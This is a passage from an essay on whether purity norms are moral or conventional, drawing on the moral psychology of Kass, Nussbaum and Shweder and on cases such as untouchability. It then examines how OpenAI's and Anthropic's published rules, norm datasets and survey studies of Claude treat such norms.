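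Kass's examples include incest between a father and a consenting daughter, sex with animals, mutilating a corpse and eating human flesh. He doubts that any argument can fully account for our horror at these acts, but he denies that this makes the horror suspect. He is more suspicious of someone who explains the wrongness of incest only by the genetic risks of inbreeding. His view directly answers Haidt's argument from moral dumbfounding, because it holds that people can be right even when they run out of reasons.

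Kass also makes a version of the charge of parochialism. He says that people who take a liberal perspective on cloning ask only whether everyone consented and whether anyone suffered bodily harm. He complains that they dismiss any further worry as "symbolic," by which they mean unreal.

Kass's best point is that we should be consistent about when we count horror as evidence. Most people treat their horror at torture as a sign that torture is wrong, without waiting for a theory to confirm it. Anyone who does this needs to explain why horror at mutilating a corpse is not evidence too. A defender of the harm-and-rights criterion can answer that horror at torture is a response to someone's suffering, which gives a reason that anyone can recognize. Kass weakens his case by adding rape and murder to his list, since we can say what is wrong with them.

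Kass has no way to tell the crucial cases from the rest. He writes that repugnance detects the violation of things "we rightfully hold dear." But people have also felt repugnance at interracial marriage, and they believed they rightfully held racial purity dear. To show they were wrong, Kass would need a standard other than repugnance, and that standard could also be used to test his horror at cloning.

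### The case against disgust

In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that disgust is an especially unreliable moral emotion. She thinks disgust is centrally about contamination, and that people recoil from waste, corpses and decay partly because these remind them that they are animals who will die. Societies then treat groups of people, including Jews, women, gay men and "untouchables," as if they were slimy, smelly or polluting, so that everyone else can feel clean. Nussbaum argues that an angry person may be mistaken but typically believes that someone has done wrongful damage, which other people can examine, whereas a disgusted person can offer only the claim that something is contaminating.

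The philosophers Peter Singer and Joshua Greene reach a similar conclusion from the origins of moral intuitions. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer argues that many of our immediate reactions are products of our evolutionary past and so deserve little weight in moral theory. Aversion to incest, for example, would have protected our ancestors from inbreeding, and they would have had it whether or not sex between adult siblings who use contraception is wrong. Greene compares the moral mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Our automatic reactions come from genes, culture or personal experience, and they work well in situations like the ones that shaped them. For unfamiliar problems, and for disputes between groups whose reactions differ, he recommends slower and more explicit reasoning.

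The argument is that disgust produces people's judgments about purity, and that they would feel disgust whether or not the acts they judge impure were wrong. Their judgments are therefore not evidence that the acts are wrong.

The first step is true of only some purity norms. A Muslim who fasts during Ramadan does not find food disgusting, and many Hindus avoid beef out of reverence for the cow. Among the students in Shenyang, disgust did not reliably predict strong convictions either. Nussbaum, Singer and Greene have a good case against relying on disgust, but it hardly applies to a believer who keeps a dietary rule because she thinks God commanded it, since showing that she is mistaken would require an argument about God.

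The second step is plausible for many of Haidt's stories. Eating a dead pet would disgust most Americans even if there were nothing wrong with it, and people in some other places eat dogs without disgust. The step is less clear for corpses, where revulsion may be mixed with respect for the person who died.

The third step is reasonable but limited. If a thermometer always reads 20 degrees, its reading is no evidence that the room is at 20 degrees, though the room may be. Similarly, showing where a purity judgment comes from removes one reason for accepting it but doesn't prove it false.

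### Whether a Western origin counts against a view

Critics who call the harm-and-rights criterion parochial are also arguing from origins. They suggest that we should doubt it because it came from secular academics in a few liberal towns. Where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true, since people in one place can be the first to notice something. Origins matter when they show that people would have held the belief whether or not it was true, which is the test Singer applies to beliefs about incest.

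By that test, the critics have a reasonable complaint. If psychologists adopted the criterion because everyone they knew took it for granted, they would have adopted it even if it had been false. This gives them reason to compare it with the alternatives, but not to reject it. The complaint loses force once someone has made that comparison and can defend the criterion with arguments that do not depend on the assumptions of their own community.

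The test applies equally to purity. Most people who believe that widows must not eat fish grew up among others who believed it, and would probably have believed something else if they had grown up in Chicago. If a local origin discredits the harm-and-rights criterion, it also discredits the rule about fish. An evolutionary origin doesn't automatically favor either side, because concern about harm also has an evolutionary history, being useful to animals that look after their young. Singer answers that some moral principles rest on reason rather than evolved feeling, such as the principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's. Defenders of purity can ask why their own considered principles should not have the same status, and Singer then has to defend his principle on its merits.

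The view that it is wrong to harm people or violate their rights is not especially Western. Hindu and Muslim children in Gujarat condemned hitting, and adults in seven very different societies condemned unprovoked violence and theft. The harm-and-rights criterion adds a more distinctive claim, that only harm, injustice or violated rights can make a rule moral. Wide agreement that cruelty is wrong does not support that claim. A designer can therefore appeal to what all cultures share to justify a rule against cruelty, but not to conclude that purity is optional.

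Agreement is also weaker evidence when people's circumstances have distorted their judgment. In *Moral Lives Across Cultures*, Wainryb and Recchia describe young people displaced by war in Colombia who thought that stealing and hurting people were wrong everywhere. Yet an unusual number of them thought it morally acceptable to steal from or hurt someone from the group that had driven out their families. Their view is understandable, but nobody would take how common it was as evidence that revenge is right.

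### Dissent within a culture

So far the argument has assumed that people within a culture agree about purity. Turiel and Cecilia Wainryb object that they often disagree, and that outsiders tend to hear from those in charge. Wainryb reports that in their research among the Druze in Israel, people appealed to duty and social roles when a husband objected to something his wife wanted to do, but to the husband's freedom to decide for himself when his wife objected to something he wanted to do. Shweder might say that such a society has a strong ethic of community, but the husbands also had a good deal of autonomy.

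People may keep a rule for years without accepting it. In a 1988 study of Indian men and women from all levels of society, many told the anthropologist Mattison Mines that their personal goals clearly conflicted with what society expected of them. Most had put off these goals until later in life, when they no longer had to fear consequences such as disinheritance. Someone who saw only how they behaved at thirty would have concluded that they were content to follow custom.

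This evidence is mainly about family authority and personal ambition, so it does not show that people secretly reject rules about food or pollution. Wainryb and Recchia also accept that most people everywhere identify with many of their culture's practices. And not every disagreement is between the powerful and the powerless. For *Moral divisions within countries between orthodoxy and progressivism*, Jensen interviewed 80 adults in India and the United States. In both countries, religiously orthodox people appealed more to the ethic of divinity, and progressives more to the ethic of autonomy. An orthodox Hindu and an orthodox American may therefore justify their moral views more like each other than like their progressive neighbors.

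The objection from dissent is most serious for rules that some people impose on others. A Jain who gives up potatoes bears the burden herself, but a widow's neighbors lose nothing when she gives up fish. Their agreement that she must do so is therefore weaker evidence for the rule than her own agreement would be.

### Untouchability and menstrual seclusion

Untouchability is the hardest case for the view that wide belief in a purity norm gives it moral authority. Higher castes in India traditionally regarded members of certain castes as polluting, and so barred them from temples, wells and kitchens. The belief meets every descriptive test for a purity norm, and it has lasted. In the India Human Development Survey of 2011–12, about 27 percent of households acknowledged practicing untouchability in some form, including about half of Brahman households.

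The people this norm degrades have fought it openly. In 1927, B. R. Ambedkar, a lawyer from an "untouchable" caste, led thousands of people to drink from a public water tank in the town of Mahad. Higher-caste residents attacked them, then performed a ritual to purify the water. Later that year, Ambedkar's followers burned a copy of the Laws of Manu, whose four social classes did not include "untouchables." Ambedkar later led the drafting of India's constitution, which abolished untouchability in 1950.

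His campaign also complicates the claim that equality is a Western import. Ambedkar had studied in New York and London, but he insisted that he took his ideals of liberty, equality and fraternity from the Buddha, not the French Revolution. He may have underestimated what he learned abroad, but people in Mahad did not need a foreign theory to resent being kept from the water.

Shweder also interviewed "Untouchable" families, who saw many purity rules as moral, as the Brahmans did, rather than merely putting up with them. But an "Untouchable" woman can agree that widows should avoid fish without agreeing that her own touch pollutes a well.

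Menstrual seclusion is harder to judge, because many of the women who observe it also defend it. In parts of western Nepal, under a custom called *chhaupadi*, menstruating women sleep in huts or sheds away from the house. Some have died there from smoke, cold or snakebite, and in 2017 Nepal made it a crime to force a woman to follow the custom. Milder restrictions are common elsewhere. Tokita-Tanabe (1999), in *Women and Tradition in India*, treats the ritual that marks a girl's first menstruation in an Orissa village as a means of controlling women's sexuality. Menon's *Making Sakti* instead describes Hindu women in Orissa who gain moral power, and the respect of those around them, through self-control, service and the management of their own impurity.

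### Shweder's reply to the dissenters

Shweder and Usha Menon answered the objection from dissent in a 1998 study of women in the Bhubaneswar temple town, which Wainryb discusses. The women were often unhappy with daily life. They complained loudly, dragged their feet and withheld advice from relatives who had failed to appreciate them. Menon and Shweder denied that this was rebellion and described the women as "active upholders of a moral order" that valued chastity, modesty, duty and self-discipline and ranked liberty and social equality low. On their account, Western feminists who interpret the complaints as a protest against the system are imposing their own values on a family quarrel.

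In *Items & Issues*, Shweder adds that it is "truly bizarre" to equate having a will of one's own with resisting one's culture. In his view, a woman who keeps a tradition after thinking about it exercises as much agency as one who rejects it. He also argues that people can share values and still behave differently. When he and his colleagues recorded where members of 160 families in the temple town slept on a single night, they found no fixed pattern, but a few local ideas about incest, protecting the vulnerable, female chastity and respect for superiors accounted for most of the choices.

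Wainryb replies that Menon and Shweder never say what would count as real resistance. She asks whether they would have described the discontent of Black Americans and women in the 1960s as grumbling within an accepted order. She also doubts that consent proves much where people have few alternatives, and cites a 1997 article about enslaved people in Mauritania who could hardly imagine rebelling. Nussbaum calls this a "deformation of desire." Others find it patronizing to tell a woman that her own values are a result of her oppression.

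Each side has a valid objection to the other, because no evidence could show that the women of Bhubaneswar reject a rule if complaints never count as dissent, or that they accept one if consent never counts as agreement. A fairer test is whether women keep a rule when they could safely refuse. By that test, the consent of a confident matriarch in the temple town is some evidence that she accepts the rule, but the consent of a teenager in a *chhaupadi* hut who fears her family is very little evidence.

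Shweder has another defense, based on moral worth rather than consent. *Shouting at the Hebrews* (Shweder, 2009), an essay on the circumcision of newborn boys, describes a liberal pluralist who does not assume that liberal ways of life should replace all others, and who does not judge a practice's moral value by whether it is liberal. This is a fair warning against treating every restriction as an injustice, but it gives no reason to think that any particular restriction is good. In *Liberal Pluralism?*, the philosopher Reich (2003) responded to Shweder's defense of female circumcision by observing that we can try to understand a practice as insiders do and still endorse our original judgment of it.

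Shweder can condemn untouchability without contradicting himself, because he holds that a culture's values may be mistaken. But then we cannot conclude that a purity norm is right from the number of people in a culture who moralize it, whether the norm restricts what a widow eats or whom people may touch. Someone who wants to defend the widow's food rule and reject untouchability needs a reason that distinguishes them. The most obvious reason is that untouchability degrades people and denies them their rights, which falls within Turiel's moral domain.

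## How AI companies' rules and norm datasets place purity norms

The argument's fourth premise is that AI designers use the harm-and-rights criterion to decide which norms are fixed and which may vary by place. We can compare this premise with the documents OpenAI and Anthropic have published about how their models should behave. Neither company calls purity norms conventions, so we have to infer how they treat these norms from what they forbid everywhere, what they let users change, and the reasons they give. Some datasets that researchers use to test models on social norms are more explicit, because they label each rule.

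### Fixed rules and defaults at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, gives every rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule, and only OpenAI can change a "system" rule. Developers and users can override many of the others with explicit instructions. Even a hint from the context can override a guideline, the lowest level. Avoiding bad language is a guideline, so the model may swear if someone asks it to talk like a realistic pirate. Haidt's newer questionnaire includes foul language among its purity items, so at least one purity norm is at the lowest level of OpenAI's ranking.

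The table shows where the 2025 version places some rules that bear on sex, religion and morality.

| Rule | Level | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| No sexual content involving minors | Root | Nobody |
| No hateful content about protected groups, including religious ones | Root | Nobody |
| No erotica or gore, except in contexts such as science or art | System | OpenAI |
| Obey applicable local law | System | OpenAI |
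| Take no side on most moral questions | User | Users and developers, by explicit instruction |
| Treat no topic as off limits | Guideline | Users and developers, even implicitly |

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists the five values that now organize it: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the most basic commitments, which OpenAI calls red lines, were unchanged and the levels of authority were essentially the same. The new version's explanation of what root rules are for puts more weight on exposing private information and breaking the law, and less on physical harm.

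OpenAI's red lines rest on human safety and human rights, which it calls "paramount." They rule out helping with torture, weapons of mass destruction, child abuse, persecution and mass surveillance, and also protect privacy and people's autonomy. Other root rules concern dangerous information, self-harm, copyright and hateful content. Almost all of these rules would count as moral by the harm-and-rights criterion, and none appeals to purity or the sacred.

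The 2025 document's rule on hateful content protects believers rather than what they believe in. Under this rule, the model should refuse to help a user insult a Hindu classmate. The document has no corresponding rule against insulting a god in a way that does not demean the god's worshippers. Someone who holds what Shweder calls the ethic of divinity may consider the insult to the god worse.

Law is a different kind of reason for a restriction, because a law can be about anything. If a country bans blasphemy or pornography, OpenAI's models may have to follow the ban there, as long as it is consistent with the company's red lines. The model must then tell the user what type of information it left out and why. A purity norm can therefore bind the model in one country, but only because a government enacted it. If the government repealed the law, this reason for following the norm would disappear,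 just as Turiel's conventions stop applying when the rule behind them is removed. However, OpenAI would treat any other local law the same way, whether or not it concerned purity.

Another of OpenAI's stated goals is to protect itself from "legal and reputational harm," so a purity norm could also influence its rules if breaking the norm would cause enough public anger. The harm-and-rights criterion explains most of OpenAI's fixed rules, but the company never adopts it as the sole test.

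### Where sexual content falls

Sexual content is a good test of the premise because many purity norms are about sex. In the 2025 Model Spec, sexual content involving minors is the only content the model must never produce. This rule plainly concerns harm, since the spec's red lines name child abuse.

OpenAI's rule on erotica is harder to classify. The company groups erotica with gore as "sensitive content," and the rule looks like a purity norm because many people find both offensive or disgusting even when nobody is hurt. But OpenAI did not defend the rule on those grounds. It said it was exploring how to allow erotica and gore in "age-appropriate contexts" while still prohibiting sexual deepfakes and revenge porn, so the limits it intended to keep concern age and consent.

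Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended this plan in October 2025, saying "We are not the elected moral police of the world" and that ChatGPT would give adults more autonomy while putting safety first for teenagers (Fortune, 2025). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had postponed the adult mode several times and had no launch date, so the restrictions on erotica still applied. Those restrictions give a believer who objects to pornography much of what she wants, though the reasons behind them differ from hers.

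In one example in OpenAI's Model Spec, a user asks whether it is okay to enjoy reading hardcore erotica with their wife. OpenAI approves an answer that calls this perfectly okay as long as it feels consensual and enjoyable to both of them. It rejects an answer that suggests considering how such interests fit with one's values, describing it as "judgmental, discouraging, and not helpful."

The model is supposed to handle moral questions differently. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, it should by default describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. It should take a side only on fundamental violations of human rights, such as genocide and slavery. Yet it takes a side on the erotica, where nobody's rights are in dispute. Either OpenAI did not see this as a moral question, or it thought that no reasonable person would object. A conservative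 Catholic or Muslim might think that it is a moral question and that reasonable people would object.

OpenAI could reply that the user asked for reassurance about private life and gave no sign of religious scruples. A user who mentioned a faith might well get a different answer. This defense is reasonable, but the default answer still uses only consent and enjoyment to judge the couple's conduct. This example is the strongest support in the Model Spec for the claim that OpenAI treats a sexual purity norm as optional.

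But OpenAI calls the euthanasia example a "moral or ethical" question even though the model is not supposed to answer it, so leaving a question open is not the same as classifying it as convention. If someone asked whether a Hindu widow may eat fish, the model would presumably describe different views, as it would for euthanasia. If someone asked whether untouchability is acceptable, it would presumably say no, as it would for slavery. OpenAI uses human rights to decide when the model should give a moral verdict, not to decide which questions are moral.

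OpenAI also expects the model to show respect for traditions it does not endorse. In another example, a user asks about jirgas, councils of elders that settle disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why communities value them and mentions criticism that some rulings conflict with human rights standards. OpenAI rejects an answer that says modern courts should replace jirgas.

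OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company leaves so much to others. If it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." It prefers not to because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Those values belong to Shweder's ethic of autonomy, so the decision to leave purity to the user also has a moral basis.

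### What localization may change

OpenAI for Countries is OpenAI's program for adapting its models to particular places. The company's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) says that AI should use local languages and accents, respect local laws, and reflect "cultural norms and values." One pilot is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum.

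Localized versions of OpenAI's own consumer products may use another language or a different tone, but they have to give the same facts with the same balance. OpenAI's red lines apply everywhere.

OpenAI promises to reflect local values, but its statement gives no example about food, sex or worship, so it is unclear how it would treat purity norms. A rule against eating beef is a matter of neither tone nor fact. A version of ChatGPT for Gujarat could report accurately that many Hindus avoid beef, and discuss the subject tactfully, without either following the rule or rejecting it. Readers can only infer that OpenAI would let such norms vary by place.

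Under the 2025 Model Spec, localization may override only guidelines, except where the law requires other changes. A local version could therefore be stricter about swearing. It might also avoid some sexual subjects, since the rule that no topic is off limits is a guideline too. But the rule against taking sides ranks higher, so OpenAI could not localize ChatGPT to teach people in Gujarat that eating beef is wrong.

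OpenAI's system adjusts mostly to the user rather than to the place. A user can ask for an answer from a Jain or Muslim point of view, but OpenAI wants the request to be explicit so that the model does not depart from objectivity because of hints. The 2026 revision also adds guidance on using memories and earlier conversations to understand what someone wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An assistant that remembers a user's diet would not have to guess it from local custom.

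The same revision adds a default on following social norms. Newsroom America reports that the value of care includes following "relevant social and professional norms." This phrase suggests manners and conduct at work more than religious duties. If OpenAI means it to cover religious rules about food or dress, it has grouped those rules with etiquette, which would be close to calling them conventions.

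### What OpenAI's public survey found

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI also asked more than 1,000 members of the public in 19 countries how its models should behave. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Many participants wanted OpenAI to be more permissive about sexual content. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that participants supported allowing erotica for consenting adults and that OpenAI deferred the change. OwnYourAI reports that a "large share" of participants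 supported it.

This is only weak evidence against the charge of parochialism. It suggests that OpenAI was stricter about sex than a large part of an international public, but the sample is a poor guide to what the world thinks about purity. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all of them had to read English. Given the class gap in Haidt's 1993 study, a survey that overrepresents educated people in many countries could easily miss the people who care most about purity.

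OpenAI also favored widely shared views by looking for preferences common to the whole group and turning those into proposed changes. A minority who thought that nobody should read erotica would have had little influence, however strongly they felt. OpenAI acknowledges that disagreements among participants can reveal cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone, and it suggests that future work could define several defaults for different value systems. It also notes that people judged erotica without having to consider children's safety or emotional reliance on the model, which are both concerns about harm.

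### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a constitution for them in January 2026. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI gives its models rules of action, while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue. Anthropic still prohibits a few things absolutely, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties and producing child sexual abuse material. For most other decisions, it asks Claude to weigh many considerations.

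The constitution lists some of these considerations, in no order of importance. They include access to information, creativity, privacy, the rule of law, fairness, people's welfare and autonomy, the safety of vulnerable groups, the interests of nonhuman beings, and political and religious freedom. The list also includes human relationships, communities and traditions.

A review on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, found the constitution's values WEIRD in tone. The constitution's list of values mostly supports this. Privacy, autonomy, fairness and access to information all belong to Shweder's ethic of autonomy. But communities, traditions and respect for legitimate authority, which the constitution mentions together with the rule of law, belong to his ethic of community. His ethic of divinity is missing. Religious freedom protects a woman's choice to keep a purity norm,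 and respect for tradition gives Claude a reason to take the norm seriously, but neither treats purity as good in itself.

Anthropic does not claim that this list is complete, and it does not want Claude to rely on one ethical theory. It points Claude to the whole human record of ethical thought and practice, which includes a great deal about purity. But where traditions disagree, it asks Claude to favor the strands that stress cooperation and fair terms for people who differ deeply. Its examples of basic values that most people share include opposition to murder, torture and lying, and support for fairness and keeping commitments, but not purity. This guidance would give more support to a Hindu reformer who wants everyone to live on fair terms than to a priest who wants to keep a temple pure.

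The constitution says Anthropic wants Claude to avoid producing things that are deceptive, harmful or "highly objectionable," and the last phrase does not fit the fourth premise well. If it adds anything to the other two, it must cover some content that is wrong to produce even though it neither harms nor deceives anyone. A graphic story about desecrating a shrine might qualify. Anthropic therefore leaves room for objections that aren't about harm, but it does not tie the phrase to purity or say whose objections count, so a strict believer and a secular novelist could both accept the phrase and still disagree about almost every case.

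According to the passage on tarot, Claude can answer a question about what a card means without discussing whether tarot predicts anything. This is not dishonest, because the context makes clear that Claude is answering within the practice, and the user can always ask what Claude thinks of tarot itself. In the same way, Claude could explain what makes a meal kosher, or why people in Bhubaneswar think a widow should avoid fish, without endorsing the rule or calling it a custom.

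Anthropic adds that Claude should be more careful where a practice may cause harm, as alternative medicine can. Presumably this means harm to health, not the soul. If so, Claude can use a believer's ideas to answer her question, but it will not use her idea of harm to decide whether the answer is dangerous.

Contrary to the LessWrong review, the Integrity Institute, an organization of people who work on online platform safety, recommended anchoring the constitution's terms in human rights law. This would make the meaning of words such as "harmful" more predictable, and many countries with very different religions have signed the main treaties. But it would also tie Claude more closely to a standard that critics such as Shweder consider too narrow.

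Human rights law does leave some room for purity norms. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets governments restrict speech and religious practice to protect public morals, if the restriction is necessary. The UN committee that monitors the treaty says such restrictions must not rest on the principles of a single tradition. A rule against public nudity might meet this condition, but a nationwide ban on beef would be less likely to.

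### Labels in norm datasets

The companies' documents seldom discuss particular purity norms, whereas datasets of social norms can contain thousands of rules about meals, visits and dress. Researchers build these datasets to train or test models. The datasets show how some people who work on AI classify such rules, but they are not company policy, so they do not show how OpenAI or Anthropic makes decisions.

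*EtiCor* (Dwivedi, Lavania and Modi, 2023) collects rules of etiquette from five regions of the world and tests whether language models can identify which behavior is acceptable in each. It groups the rules under headings such as dining, visits, travel and business. A successor, *EtiCor++* (2025), extends the collection and measures whether models' answers are biased toward some regions.

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) uses about 2,600 short stories based on etiquette in 75 countries. The stories draw on the Cultural Atlas, an Australian guide to the customs and beliefs of different countries. The model has to judge whether a character's behavior is socially acceptable. The researchers sometimes tell it only the country, sometimes add a general value, and sometimes give it the exact rule.

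Both datasets explicitly classify their rules as etiquette, so a rule against serving pork to guests in Jordan would be grouped with rules about when to arrive and where to sit. Both also make the right answer depend on the region or country. That suits seating arrangements, but a Muslim host may think the rule about pork comes from God and applies to Muslims in Chicago too. Neither dataset is designed to record whether the people who keep a rule think an authority could lift it, or whether they think it still applies to them abroad.

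The researchers could fairly reply that they set out to study etiquette and never claimed that all the rules they collected were conventions in Turiel's sense. A test of whether a model can identify what to serve in Jordan is useful whatever the rule's status. But it would be a mistake for a developer to use the scores as evidence that a model's answers respect a religion, because a model with a perfect score could still give a Muslim student in Chicago the answer that the rule about pork does not apply there.

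*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) has separate labels for morality and social norms. It contains 292,000 short rules that crowdworkers wrote about everyday situations, such as "it is rude to run a blender at 5am." Workers marked whether each rule was about morality, a social norm, advice or simply how things are. They also marked which of Haidt's moral foundations it involved, including sanctity.

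The labels for sanctity and for social norms are separate, so a worker can mark a rule as involving sanctity and also as a social norm rather than as morality. This is the classification that Shweder and Haidt criticize, but here a crowdworker makes it, not a psychologist or a company. The situations came largely from American sources, including advice columns and online forums, and the workers were mostly American. Their labels show which rules these workers call moral, and a worker in Bhubaneswar might classify the same rules differently.

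## How language models respond to questions about purity

A company's written rules may be a poor guide to how its models behave, because the models also learn from a great deal of text that the company did not write. The fourth premise therefore needs to be tested against the models' answers. Researchers have asked models survey questions about sex, given them psychologists' tests of purity, and examined whether they internally represent moral rules differently from other norms.

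### Claude's answers to a values survey

The most direct evidence comes from *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026), which compared the answers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, with averages from 90 countries. The 55 questions came from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world the same questions about religion, family, politics and morals. Pourdavood chose questions on which countries disagree sharply.

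Claude had to pick the option that best represented its view, without explaining. Pourdavood asked each question five times. For some questions, Claude had to rate how justifiable an act is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

| Act | Claude's answer | Lowest country average | Highest country average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 10 | 1.12 | 9.02 |
| Sex before marriage | 10 | 1.12 | 8.83 |
| Death penalty | 1 | 1.67 | 7.18 |
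| Parents beating children | 1 | 1.23 | 6.01 |

These answers roughly fit the harm-and-rights criterion, since Claude fully accepted the sexual acts and fully rejected the violent ones. Its ratings of about 8 for divorce and 5 for prostitution and casual sex fit less well. Harm could explain the lower ratings for divorce, which can hurt children, and prostitution, which can involve exploitation. But it is hard to see why a model applying only that criterion would rate casual sex five points below sex before marriage. These ratings also contradict Pourdavood's statement that Claude took an extreme position on every such question.

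On 31 of the 47 questions that Claude answered more than once, its position lay outside the range of the 90 country averages. Pourdavood concludes that Claude holds positions that no human population holds. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because a country can average 10 only if everyone in it answers 10. Anyone who answers 10 on homosexuality, meaning that it is always justifiable, is also outside the range of country averages, and some people in the country that averaged 9.02 must have given that answer.

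The pattern across all the questions is better evidence of a cultural leaning. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with the averages for Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand, and least with those for Pakistan (0.29) and Libya (0.28). The United States ranked fourteenth, at 0.77. Claude's outlook is therefore closer to that of secular northern Europe than to that of the United States, where Anthropic is based.

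Claude often refused to say whether it believed in God, heaven or hell, though it readily denied that men make better leaders than women. Many believers condemn sex outside marriage because they believe God forbids it or that it damages the soul, but Claude answered the question about sex without answering the one about God, as if the two were unrelated.

### Naming the user's country

Pourdavood also turned each survey question into a request for advice. In one, a father writes that his 19-year-old son has just come out as gay. The father's parents want him to make clear that this is wrong, his wife wants to support their son fully, and he is torn. Claude answered every request once with no country added and once for each of 12 countries, with an opening sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt." Pourdavood then had Claude Sonnet 4 itself read all 715 answers and rate the view each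 one implied on the original survey scale.

Naming the country barely changed Claude's advice. The mean effect was 0.108, on a standard measure where 0.2 counts as small, and no country produced a statistically significant shift. However, in the 11 countries with survey data, the view implied by the advice changed in a quarter of the cases, and 60 percent of those changes were toward what people in the country think.

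Claude explicitly deferred to the user's culture or personal values in only 3.5 percent of its answers. It did so most often, in 8.5 percent of answers, on the group of questions that includes sex, abortion and euthanasia, and never on questions about gender and family. Its answers to the first group were usually cautious in tone, and 76 percent of them set out several views while leaning toward one.

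The results may not hold for newer models. Pourdavood repeated the survey questions on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and found nearly the same profile (a correlation of 0.96), but both models date from 2025. Pourdavood also interprets the answers in light of principles that Anthropic published years before its January 2026 constitution, so the results provide little evidence about models trained on the later document. The results also cannot show that any written principles produced the answers, which may have come from the training text instead.

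Forcing Claude to choose an option also made it answer more often. When Pourdavood removed the instruction to give a view, refusals rose from 15 to 44 percent. But on the 33 questions that Claude answered both with and without the instruction, its answers were almost identical, so the instruction seems to have drawn out more answers without changing them. Another weakness is that the study used Claude to judge Claude. A human coder checked 40 of the judgments and agreed with nearly all of them, though Pourdavood notes that this coder and the model share a Western perspective.

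### Deferring to a norm and overriding it

A model defers to a norm when it applies the norm because the user, or the people around the user, hold it. It overrides a norm when it gives a verdict or advice that conflicts with a norm they hold. A model that treated rules about sex as local conventions would defer to the norms of the user's location. It would tell someone in Stockholm that sex before marriage is fine and someone in Cairo that it is wrong there, much as the children in Turiel's research thought wearing pajamas was fine in a school that allowed it.

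Claude said that sex before marriage is always justifiable, and its advice hardly changed from one country to the next. The Chicago residents similarly thought that the widow was free to choose what she ate, even in India.

These results are therefore evidence against the claim that Claude treats sexual purity as convention. They support the broader claim that it takes a contestable moral stance, and that stance is bolder than the charge suggests. A conservative Muslim in Cairo might complain that a deferential model mistakes God's law for an Egyptian custom, whereas her complaint about Claude would be that its answers treat that law as mistaken.

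The survey answers are better evidence of overriding than the advice is. The father in the example never says that he thinks homosexuality is wrong, and his son will suffer if the family rejects him. Many religious conservatives would also tell the father to be kind. Yet the judge had to convert Claude's advice into a number for how justifiable homosexuality is. Rejection hurts a son in Egypt as much as in Sweden, which may explain some of the steadiness across countries.

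It may also be right to give a user's location little weight, since an assistant that assumed every Egyptian wanted conservative advice would misjudge secular Egyptians. Varying what users say about their own beliefs, which Pourdavood did not do, would be more revealing. If a woman writes that her faith forbids sex before marriage and asks how to explain this to her boyfriend, a model that questions the rule is overriding a norm she has chosen.

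The study also covers only part of the subject, since its questions that bear on purity are about sex, and none that Pourdavood describes is about diet or the treatment of sacred things. The survey doesn't ask for reasons, so some of the people who call homosexuality unjustifiable may be thinking of harm to families rather than purity.

### What models know about local norms

A model could give the same advice everywhere because it lacks information about what people in other countries think. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have this information in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*. They had models estimate how acceptable people in each country find acts such as drinking alcohol, abortion and sex before marriage, then compared the estimates with the World Values Survey and a 2013 Pew Research Center survey of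 39 countries.

Many older or smaller models did no better than guessing, and some did worse. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, tracked the surveys much more closely. Size alone did not ensure accuracy, since the estimates of one 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 had almost no relationship to either survey.

Pew let respondents call an act morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or "not a moral issue." The third answer is directly relevant to the charge of parochialism, because people who choose it are saying that the act falls outside morality. But Mohammadi and colleagues scored it as zero, the same as a refusal to answer. Their results can therefore show whether a model correctly identifies where people condemn sex before marriage, but not whether it identifies where people consider it a moral issue.

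Describing a norm accurately is also different from following it when giving advice. A model might correctly report that most people in a country disapprove of sex before marriage and still give a user there the same advice it would give a Swedish user.

Models have more trouble imitating people from a particular country. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six open models to answer the newer Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2) as if they came from each of 19 countries. Real people's answers varied widely between countries, particularly on purity, authority and loyalty. A small version of Llama 3.1 gave answers that varied less, and a small Mistral model gave statistically indistinguishable answers across countries on 34 of the 36 statements.

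The flattening was not universal. A small Qwen model distinguished between countries on 34 of the 36, although this doesn't show that the differences it gave were correct. Münker also reports how far models were from people on average, but one of these gaps is 4.3 points, and two answers on a five-point scale can differ by at most 4, so the sizes are hard to interpret.

Models can also err by attributing purity values to people based on their surroundings. Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, showed models pictures of the same person in different settings and asked about the person's values. One Qwen model mentioned sanctity and loyalty relatively more often when the setting was a Hindu temple or a Shinto shrine, and favored care when it was a Christian church. Another model, Molmo, hardly varied its answers.

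### How models score on tests of purity

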